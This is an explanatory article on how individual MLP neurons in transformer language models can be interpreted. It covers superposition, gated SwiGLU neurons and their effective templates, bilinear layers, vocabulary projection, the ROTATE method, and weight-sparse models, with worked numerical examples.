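Google DeepMind's researchers considered their attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure, though in hindsight not a surprising one. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball, so the model has to memorize each fact separately. There is almost no general rule to learn, so nothing in training favors tidy intermediate steps. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of whole numbers to random labels, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the team knew all of the data.

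The team recommended treating the early MLP layers as a kind of lookup table for multi-token names, much as researchers already treat the embeddings of single tokens. Researchers can then study which facts the resulting vector contains, and how later layers use them, without knowing how the table works. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team had essentially given up on working out the mechanism, but they did not claim to have shown that it cannot be understood.

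The experiment was motivated by the idea that a model stores more facts than it has neurons, but it tested only 1,500 facts in five layers with about 50,000 neurons. For these facts alone, Pythia could have used more than 30 neurons per athlete. The need to share neurons comes from everything else the model stores, which the team guessed to be more than 50,000 facts, and the experiment did not measure that need.

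### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. This is plausible for two reasons. First, most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. Few texts mention chess openings, and fewer mention both chess openings and rivers. Second, as the GPT-3 estimate showed, a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The dot product of two random unit vectors with d entries is typically about 1/√d in size, which is only 0.02 in Pythia's residual stream.

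Sparsity limits how many of these overlaps add up. If k other features are active in random directions in d dimensions, their combined interference with any one feature is typically about √(k/d). For 30 active features in 2,560 dimensions, that is 0.11, small enough for a threshold to remove. For 2,560 active features, it is 1, as large as the signal.

A small example shows how this makes neurons polysemantic. Suppose neuron A activates for rivers, neuron B activates for chess, and both activate at 0.7 for French text. Three templates in a later layer detect these features from the two activations, each pointing in the direction of its feature: (1, 0) for rivers, (0, 1) for chess and (0.7, 0.7) for French.

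| Text contains | A, B | Scores without bias: rivers, chess, French | Activations with a bias of −0.75: rivers, chess, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0.7 | 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Chess | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0.7 | 0, 0.25, 0 |
| French | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.98 | 0, 0, 0.23 |
| Rivers and chess | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.65 |

Without a bias, a text about rivers with no French in it gives the French template a score of 0.7. The bias of −0.75 removes all such false scores when only one feature is present. It doesn't remove the false score for a text about both rivers and chess, which activates the French template more strongly than French itself does. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, rivers and chess occur together in one text in 10,000, and fitting three features into two neurons is worth the rare error. If each occurs in half of all texts, the error affects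 a quarter of them.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in toy models trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When every feature was always present, a model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of this idea, illustrates the risk with a network that mistakes "dog" and "heart" together for "apple". A regular pentagon carries this risk because the sum of two features that are not neighbours points exactly at the feature between them.

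If superposition is common, a row of W_in is likely to be a sum of unrelated patterns. Neuron A's trigger examples would be about rivers, which activate it at 1, and leave out the French texts, which activate it at 0.7. Many researchers have therefore switched from studying single neurons to studying directions across many neurons, which they find with sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

### Storing features and computing them

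A model can represent more features in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions without making any neuron polysemantic. Each MLP layer in Pythia has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Even if each neuron matched only one concept, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular, so the layer would write superposed features into the stream. A template that reads from the stream then picks up some interference from other features, but it can still be a template for one concept.

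Computing an AND requires a nonlinearity, and an MLP layer has only one per neuron. If a layer has to compute more ANDs than it has neurons, each neuron must take part in several, and a row no longer matches a single fact. *Fact Finding* tried to observe this in a real model, Pythia. Its results show that the lookup involves many neurons and several layers in sequence, but they don't show that Pythia shares its neurons in this way.

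### Polysemanticity without superposition

A neuron's response to unrelated things is an observation, and superposition is only one possible cause. Suppose a layer represents just two features, r for rivers and c for chess, each either 0 or 1, with two neurons:

A = 1 + r + c

B = 1 + r − c

Neuron A rises with both features, r and c, while neuron B rises with r and falls with c. There are only two features for the two neurons, and we can recover both without interference, since r = (A + B)/2 − 1 and c = (A − B)/2. The rows here are mixtures that a change of coordinates would separate exactly, so a method that searches for more features than neurons would be unsuited to this case.

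Models may also encode information in how strongly a neuron activates, as in the layer that Dugan and colleagues constructed. The row of such a neuron is useful only if you also know what each activation level means. Finally, a network may memorize its data without any features a person could name, as with the random templates of Garcia and colleagues or with pure hashing, and then its rows don't correspond to concepts.

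### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Another possibility is that many neurons only look polysemantic because researchers have described them badly. Nick Cammarata, who worked on OpenAI's project to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, argued this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that activates on cat faces and the fronts of cars. A paper he co-wrote in 2020 had made it a standard case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape shared by a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron activates on foxes and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron for animals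 should have responded to the dobermann. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he has since revised the essay to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

He calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns one pattern and then adds related ones, which can end up very different from the first. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. In recursive generalization, a neuron groups things because they are similar, not because they rarely occur together, as superposition would predict.

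In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with 1.7% of all neurons in the 2023 project.

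Those two figures for GPT-2 XL measure different things. The 1.7% corresponds to the 5,203 neurons whose GPT-4 description explained more than half of the variation in their activations. The 70% depends on a judgement about whether a neuron's various triggers belong together. thezvi likewise warns against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, though he considers the work important.

Neel Nanda, who led the *Fact Finding* study, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. For example, Cammarata would count the "iy" neuron as one neuron with one history, but the annotators in Geva and colleagues' 2020 study would probably have recorded two or three patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in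 random directions, so a unifying idea also has to predict new cases, as the V shape did with the dobermann. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

If he is right, a typical row is a template for one thing after all, but the obvious label for it is often wrong. Researchers would do better to look for what the trigger examples share than to list them as separate concepts. Even then, the activation alone would not show which trigger is present. For example, a high value on the "iy" neuron could mean either the letters or the phrase.

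The baseball neuron would be a good place to try this. A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that "goal" fits the neuron better than it seems to, because the neuron also suppresses American football, and "goal" points to soccer rather than American football. If so, the neuron should activate on other words that rule out American football, such as "wicket" or "penalty shootout". The suggestion does not explain why the neuron activates on "External".

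## Neurons with two templates: the gated layers of current models

GPT-2 and Pythia give each neuron one template, but most current open models use gated MLP layers, where each neuron has two. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, a common kind of gated layer. Google's Gemma models use a close relative, GeGLU. In both, a neuron's activation is

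a = σ(g) · u, with g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

Here w_gate is the neuron's gate row and w_up is its up row. We call g the gate score and u the up score. The function σ is smooth and similar to ReLU. As in a plain layer, the neuron multiplies its output vector v by a and adds the result to the layer's output. The formula has no biases, and neither do some current models, such as OLMo.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several kinds of MLP layer in otherwise identical models. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same. The loss, where lower is better, came out as follows:

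| Layer | Activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(g) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(g) | 1.679 |
| Bilinear | g · u | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g) · u | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g) · u | 1.633 |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function didn't help by itself. Most of the gain came from multiplying two scores, which helped even in the bilinear layer, where no nonlinearity acts on either score. Shazeer didn't explain why the multiplication helps.

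### GELU and SiLU in place of ReLU

The two smooth functions have simple formulas:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both multiply z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. ReLU does the same with a number that jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0.

| z | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
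| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GELU | −0.0001 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 4.00 |
| SiLU | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 3.93 |

Unlike ReLU, SiLU does not output exactly zero for negative scores, and a slightly negative score has more effect than a very negative one. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, near z = −1.3.

The length of the gate row also matters more than a row's length did with ReLU. In a SwiGLU neuron, we can still multiply the up row by ten and divide the output vector by ten without changing the layer. This doesn't work for the gate row, because SiLU(10) is 10.0 but ten times SiLU(1) is 7.3. A longer gate row makes the gate open more sharply and behave more like ReLU.

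For large positive scores, all three functions are nearly equal to z. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested whether trained models depend on this part of the curve. Suppressing it made small SwiGLU models (9 million and 30 million parameters) perform worse.

### Four combinations of signs

The up score can be negative, and no function cuts it off. Suppose the two scores are 2 and 3 in size:

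| Gate score | Up score | SiLU of gate score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

When the gate score is positive, the neuron adds its output vector if the up score is positive and subtracts it if the up score is negative. If adding the vector raises the score of "hot" and lowers that of "cold", subtracting it does the reverse. Geva and colleagues could give each neuron in their ReLU model one fixed ranking of tokens, but a gated neuron also has the reversed ranking, which is why Choi and colleagues described each Llama neuron twice.

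When the gate score is negative, SiLU lies between −0.28 and 0, so the activation is at most 0.28 times as large as the up score. To reach a magnitude of 5, the activation would need an up score of at least 18 in magnitude. Consistent with this, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that strong activations nearly always come with a positive gate score. Among these activations, positive and negative up scores were about equally common.

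The labels "positive" and "negative" are arbitrary. If we flip the signs of both the up row and the output vector, all of the neuron's activations change sign, but it still adds the same vector to the residual stream.

Multiplication also gives an AND gate without a bias. If the hand-set neuron for Michael Jordan uses M as the gate row and J as the up row, its activation is SiLU(1) · 1 = 0.73 for "Michael Jordan". It is 0 for "Michael Phelps", whose up score is 0, and for "Alexis Jordan", whose gate score is 0. Doubling the vector for "Michael Phelps" wrongly switched on the plain neuron, but here the activation stays at 0. Overlap still causes errors. If the vectors for the two surnames have a dot product of 0.3, "Michael Phelps" gets an activation of 0.22.

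### One effective template for each sign

Shabalin and Piotrowski show that when a gated neuron activates strongly, we can treat it as having one effective template for positive activations and another for negative ones. This simplification lets us determine what the neuron detects without interpreting both rows.

When the gate score is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product of the two scores. (At g = 4, SiLU is less than 2% below g.) We can write this product with a matrix:

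g · u = xᵀ (w_gate w_upᵀ) x

The matrix w_gate w_upᵀ contains every product of an entry of the gate row and an entry of the up row. Because the same x stands on both sides, swapping the two rows changes nothing, and we can use the average of both orders:

S = ½ (w_gate w_upᵀ + w_up w_gateᵀ)

S is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix stretches or flips without turning. Suppose the two rows are perpendicular and both have length L. Multiplying out gives

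S (w_up + w_gate) = ½L² (w_up + w_gate)

S (w_up − w_gate) = −½L² (w_up − w_gate)

Any vector perpendicular to both rows gives zero. The sum and the difference of the rows are therefore the only directions that matter, and the product becomes

g · u = ¼ [(w_up + w_gate) · x]² − ¼ [(w_up − w_gate) · x]²

Among inputs of equal length, the product is largest for those along the sum and most negative for those along the difference. To check this, take w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), with inputs of length 10:

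| Input | Gate score | Up score | Product | Activation with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (8, 6) | 8 | 6 | 48 | 48.0 |
| (7.07, 7.07) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 50 | 50.0 |
| (7.07, −7.07) | 7.07 | −7.07 | −50 | −50.0 |
| (−7.07, −7.07) | −7.07 | −7.07 | 50 | 0.04 |
| (−7.07, 7.07) | −7.07 | 7.07 | −50 | −0.04 |

The input (10, 0) matches the gate row perfectly but produces no activation, so reading the gate row alone would be misleading. The sum isn't a complete substitute for the two rows either, because a plain ReLU neuron with the template (1, 1) and no bias would have an activation of 10 on this input.

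The last two inputs show what the gate contributes. A product of two scores is the same for x and −x, but SiLU nearly removes the case in which the gate score is negative. This settles which end of each line counts. The strongest positive activation is at w_up + w_gate, and the strongest negative one is at w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski write the second template as w_up − w_gate because they derive it from the gradient, the direction in which the activation rises fastest:

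gradient of a ≈ u · w_gate + g · w_up

If u = −g, this equals g · (w_up − w_gate), and moving x in that direction makes the activation less negative. Finding inputs that make the activation strongly negative therefore requires reversing the sign.

The simplification assumes that the two rows have the same length. If they don't, the eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the rows after each is scaled to length 1. With a gate row of (3, 0) and an up row of (0, 1), the best input direction is halfway between them, at 45 degrees. The plain sum, (3, 1), is only 18 degrees from the gate row, and an input along it produces 60% of the largest possible product. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead require the two scores to be of similar size on the inputs in question, so that the gradient gives both rows similar weight.

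The range of the product also depends on the angle between the rows. If the cosine of that angle is c, the largest and smallest products for inputs of a fixed length are in the ratio (1 + c) to −(1 − c). When the rows are perpendicular (c = 0), these two products are equal in size. At c = 0.5, the largest is three times the size of the smallest, and at c = 1 the product is never negative. In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, the rows were approximately perpendicular.

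They also checked the prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B. The average direction of the gradient at strong activations roughly matched the sum and the difference. But only a small share of a typical neuron's activations are strongly positive or negative. Most are near zero, where one score can be much larger than the other and the effective templates may describe the input poorly.

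### Layers without the nonlinearity

If σ is the only obstacle to exact analysis, one could train a model without it. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies Shazeer's bilinear layer, where the activation is exactly g · u. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), introduced the method and credits Sharkey with pointing out in 2023 that such layers are easier to analyse.

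Each neuron in a bilinear layer has a symmetric matrix S, as above, and these matrices can be added up. Choose any direction p in the layer's output, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 5 in a classifier of handwritten digits. Multiply each neuron's matrix by the dot product of its output vector with p, and call the total Q. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of Q, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the layer's output y satisfies

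p · y = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

This holds for every input and can be calculated without data. Each eigenvector is a template for one output of the whole layer. These eigenvectors are fixed, whereas the template for a class in a ReLU network changes whenever the input switches a neuron on or off. Shabalin and Piotrowski's effective templates come from the same calculation for a single neuron, whose matrix has only two nonzero eigenvalues.

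In the digit classifier, the leading eigenvectors look like parts of digits. The first two for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at different heights, and the next two detect the bottom part. Pearce and colleagues retrained the classifier several times, and the top eigenvectors from different runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by about 0.01%. We can again view each template as an image, but its dot product with the input is squared, so a picture and its negative match equally well.

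Pearce and colleagues also trained small bilinear language models. In one with six layers, they examined an SAE feature that activates on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes "good", "safe" and "nice". Judging by the weights, the feature is close to an AND of two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one for a prediction of words like "bad". Its matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. A single gated neuron with perpendicular rows has the same pattern, though this feature draws on the whole layer. A "bad" prediction alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel. When there is also a negation, the positive contribution is larger. The two eigenvectors reproduce the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

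They picked this example because it was clear, but across three models, a single eigenvector still gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activation on the inputs where the feature was active. In language models, the method still depends on data, because the features come from sparse autoencoders. An eigenvector also may not match a single concept, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular to each other even when the concepts' directions are not.

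Removing the nonlinearity raises the loss only slightly in small models. With about 30 million parameters and the same training data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With the same training time, the gap shrank to 0.001. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually flattening SiLU into a straight line during further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept SiLU. The Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models named earlier keep the nonlinearity, so the analysis remains an approximation for them.

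### Strengthening or removing what a neuron detects

So far we have looked only at the input side. A neuron's output vector may point along one of its input rows, against it or somewhere else. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, sort neurons by the cosines between these vectors. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 in either direction. This is a high bar, since two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length in OLMo-7B, typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B:

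| Class | Cosine of up row and output vector | Cosine of gate row and output vector | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | beyond ±0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | within ±0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | beyond ±0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | within ±0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | within ±0.5 | beyond ±0.5 | 6.8% |
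| Orthogonal output | within ±0.5 | within ±0.5 | 54.6% |

The conditional classes are the easiest to understand. Suppose a unit vector r represents "review" as the next word, and the residual stream contains s times r. A neuron has r as both its up row and its output vector, and its gate row detects something unrelated, such as a context that calls for a noun. Leaving normalization aside, its up score is s, so it adds σ(g) · s · r. The amount of "review" in the stream changes from s to

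s · (1 + σ(g))

The gate score controls how much the neuron scales the "review" component. At a score of 2, the neuron multiplies the component by 2.76, whether it is positive or negative. At a score of 0, it leaves the component unchanged. If the output vector is −½r instead, the factor is 1 − ½σ(g). This is 0.12 at a gate score of 2, so the neuron removes nearly all of the component.

In an unconditional enrichment neuron, the gate row also points along r or directly against it. For example, the output vector of neuron 4737 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B promotes "review", and its cosines with the up row and gate row are 0.71 and 0.50. Gerstner and Schütze searched 20 million tokens of training text for the neuron's strongest activations. The highest, 13.75, was at a line break after the description of an e-book, just before the word "Reviews". The most negative was only −2.25. The neuron therefore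 mostly strengthens a prediction that earlier layers have begun to make, much as Pythia's baseball neuron amplifies a baseball signal.

### Where each class occurs

Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they consider representative, 25% of neurons write along a direction that the neurons themselves detect, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons are in the conditional enrichment class. In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's up row and its output vector is positive in the earlier layers and negative in the last few.

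Some models depart from this pattern. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, almost none of the layers just after it, and about 25% of each layer from 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons make up 17% of layer 9 of 16. The findings also differ from those for GPT-2, a model with plain layers, where output vectors that oppose their templates occur mostly in earlier layers.

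Few cosines come close to 1, so even an enrichment neuron doesn't just copy its input. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" to a vector that already represents Ireland, and that this is an early step in recalling facts. They suggest that depletion in the last layers removes information the model doesn't need to predict the next word. They have not ablated the neurons to test either idea.

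### What the cosines leave open

A neuron classified by its weights as removing a direction may not always do so. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B is in the depletion class, and its output vector points away from "again". Its strongest positive activation, 5.12, occurs before "Meanwhile", where it suppresses "again" as expected for its class. But where "again" is a plausible next word and already weakly present, the gate score is slightly negative and the up score is positive. SiLU turns the gate score into a small negative number, so the activation is negative. The neuron then subtracts a vector that points away from "again", which strengthens the word. If the gate function were ReLU, the activation here would be zero.

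The same neuron shows that we can't tell from the weights which inputs occur. The cosine between its two input rows is −0.72, so its strongest negative activation could in principle be about six times as large as its strongest positive one. But in the text that Gerstner and Schütze searched, the most negative activation was −3.48, smaller in magnitude than the strongest positive one.

Two perpendicular rows can still detect the same concept. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a concept, both rows partly match it, and their sum matches it exactly. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes detection more precise because a strong positive activation requires both scores to be positive, which rules out more inputs than requiring only one.

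Neuron 4180 in layer 29 seems to work this way. The cosine between its rows is −0.03, but under the vocabulary projection both align with "here", and its output vector promotes "there". Its strongest activation is on "or" in the phrase "here or there". Gerstner and Schütze chose the neurons in this example and the previous two for their clear effect on particular words, and all are in the last layers, so they don't show how common such behavior is. A neuron whose rows both detect "here" can have the same cosines as one that requires two unrelated things, such as a first name and a surname. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find out what each row represents.

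## Reading a neuron from its weights alone

To collect trigger examples, a researcher has to run the model on a large corpus, and the examples found depend on the corpus. Reading the neuron's row of weights directly would avoid both problems, because the row is the same for every text. But its entries are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no individual meaning in an ordinary transformer. Some researchers therefore translate rows into tokens from the model's vocabulary. Others train models in which most entries of each row are zero, so there are far fewer entries to interpret.

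### Translating rows into tokens

Vocabulary projection, which Geva and colleagues used on output vectors, also works on templates. A token's embedding has as many entries as a template, so we can take its dot product with the template. If we ignore the bias and the normalization, this dot product is the match score the neuron would have with only that token's embedding in the residual stream. For an output vector, we use the token's unembedding instead, and the dot product shows how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score.

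Suppose a model has four tokens and uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, as Google's Gemma 2 does. One of its neurons has the template (2, 0, −1) and the output vector (0, 3, 0):

| Token | Token's vector | Dot product with template | Dot product with output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ride | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| horse | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| saddle | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
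| school | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 |

Judging by its weights, this neuron responds to riding, responds less if the text is about school, and makes "saddle" more likely.

In a model with separate embeddings and unembeddings, we can project a template through either. If "ride" scores high through the embeddings, the neuron responds to the token "ride". If it scores high through the unembeddings, the neuron responds when earlier layers have begun to predict "ride" as the next word.

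How well this works depends on the layer. The first MLP layer receives something close to the token embeddings, but later layers also receive features that don't correspond to any token, such as being inside a quotation. The projection doesn't show when a neuron responds to such a feature, because even a random vector has 50 highest-scoring tokens. Output vectors are hardest to read in early layers, because many later layers transform what the neuron writes before it reaches the unembedding.

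### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

If a row mixes several concepts, its list of top tokens may be a jumble. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduced ROTATE, a method that splits a row or an output vector into several directions with clearer projections. It looks for directions that have extreme scores on a few tokens and unremarkable scores on the rest. The statistic for this is kurtosis:

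kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

where z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The fourth power makes a few extreme scores count for more than many ordinary ones. Subtracting 3 sets the kurtosis of a normal distribution to zero. In a vocabulary of 100 tokens, suppose that some have a score of 1 and the others 0. The kurtosis is 95 if one token has a score of 1, 5.1 if ten do, and −2 if fifty do.

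To test whether high kurtosis indicates a single concept, Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons from Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that an earlier study had found to promote one concept each. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. But these neurons were already known to have a single theme in their vocabulary projections, so the comparison doesn't show that a neuron that responds to one concept in real text will have high kurtosis.

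### How ROTATE splits a weight vector

ROTATE turns the weight vector w into a new vector v of the same length (strictly speaking, it reflects w rather than rotating it). It adjusts v by gradient descent to minimize

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's projection) + 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and v. The first term rewards a high kurtosis, and the rest penalizes moving away from w. Suppose w is (1, 1), an equal mixture of a "ride" direction (1, 0) and a "mother" direction (0, 1). Turning it all the way to "ride" means a cosine of 0.71 and a penalty of 0.29. With λ at 0.3, one of the values that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, this lowers the loss only if 1 + kurtosis becomes at least 2.7 times as large.

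After each search, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, so the next search has to find different ones. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 searches per vector and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels. Searches from different random starting points found nearly the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching channels.

The main example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a gated model. Its activation is positive on code and formal text about plus and minus signs, and negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". The gate row has one channel for "negative" and another for "until", so either can open the gate. The up row has a channel for "negative" and "positive", so the first kind of text gets a positive up score. The up row also opposes the "until" texts, so their up score is negative. When the activation is positive, the output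 vector promotes "negative" and "positive". When it is negative, the neuron subtracts the same vector, which promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

Other neurons fit a single concept less neatly. The gate row of neuron 6528 in the same layer has channels for riding, platforms and school, and the neuron's output vector suppresses "ride" and promotes "mother".

A row's channels together point in almost the same direction as the row itself, with a cosine above 0.95, partly because the loss keeps every channel close to the row. Even so, a channel's words are rarely prominent in the row's own projection. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in that projection. Tokens drawn at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so evidence that the words belong to the neuron has to come from text, not from these ranks. Avrahamy and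 colleagues, however, take the ranks as a sign that ROTATE finds words that plain projection misses.

### ROTATE's channels tested on text

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and up to five texts that match it strongly, so only the step that splits neurons into channels uses no data. Another prompt then produced 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron activated significantly more on the fitting sentences.

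For comparison, they described each gate row by the 15 features of a sparse autoencoder that align with it best. The table gives the better of two ways of describing these features:

| Share of descriptions that passed | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
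| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

ROTATE does best in every layer, but more than half of its channels in Gemma fail the test. The test is also fairly lenient. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of useless descriptions should pass by luck, but 17% to 25% of the random baseline's descriptions pass. Plain vocabulary projection does much worse than ROTATE. When Avrahamy and colleagues took its top tokens in batches of 50, only 10% of the descriptions passed.

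A test of more layers confirmed that early ones are harder to read in Llama but found no such pattern in Gemma. In Llama, about 50% of channels passed in layers 4 and 8, compared with 71% in layer 18. In Gemma, the share was between 43% and 47% in all five layers tested, from layer 2 to layer 24. This may be because ROTATE projects every row through the unembedding, which in Gemma is also the embedding and so suits early layers too.

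Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate row. On texts that matched the removed channel best, the neuron's activation fell to nearly zero. On texts that matched another channel, it barely changed. If v has length 1, removing it from w changes the dot product with an input x to

w · x − (w · v)(v · x)

ROTATE keeps w · v large, and each channel's texts are those for which its v · x is larger than any other channel's. Much of the result therefore follows from the formula, whatever the channel's words are. The test shows that the channels divide up the neuron's inputs, but not that each channel's words correctly describe its share of them.

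### Comparison with descriptions based on activations

For 150 Llama neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues merged each neuron's channel descriptions into two descriptions of up to 50 words, one for positive activations and one for negative. They compared these with the descriptions that Choi and colleagues produced from trigger examples. They gave a language model a text that activated the neuron, and the model picked the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, the model picked ROTATE's description in 63% to 69% of the comparisons. We would expect descriptions based on the very highest activations to be weakest on these texts.

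On these moderate activations, ROTATE also did well against a simpler method that combined 20 trigger examples with the raw vocabulary projection. The two methods were nearly tied on the top 100 texts.

The rules of the comparison favour descriptions that list many themes. The judge had to choose a description if any one of its themes explained the text, and not count the other themes against it. ROTATE's description of one neuron covers sleep, returning, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays. On a piece of C++ code, it won against a description that was mainly about sleep. But for another neuron, active on "poem", ROTATE's description listed code, word fragments, Slavic languages and coupons, and it lost to Choi and colleagues' "references to poetic forms, styles, or innovation".

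ROTATE can only find concepts that tokens can express. Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text, and others adjust the model's confidence without favouring particular words. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover neurons like these.

### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary model, nearly every entry of a template is nonzero, so each neuron reads from nearly every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

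The limit gives the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they otherwise lack. We can rotate the stream of an ordinary transformer freely, but here a rotation would give the templates more nonzero entries than the limit allows. The limit therefore favors putting a concept on one coordinate rather than spreading it over hundreds, so we can read a template one entry at a time.

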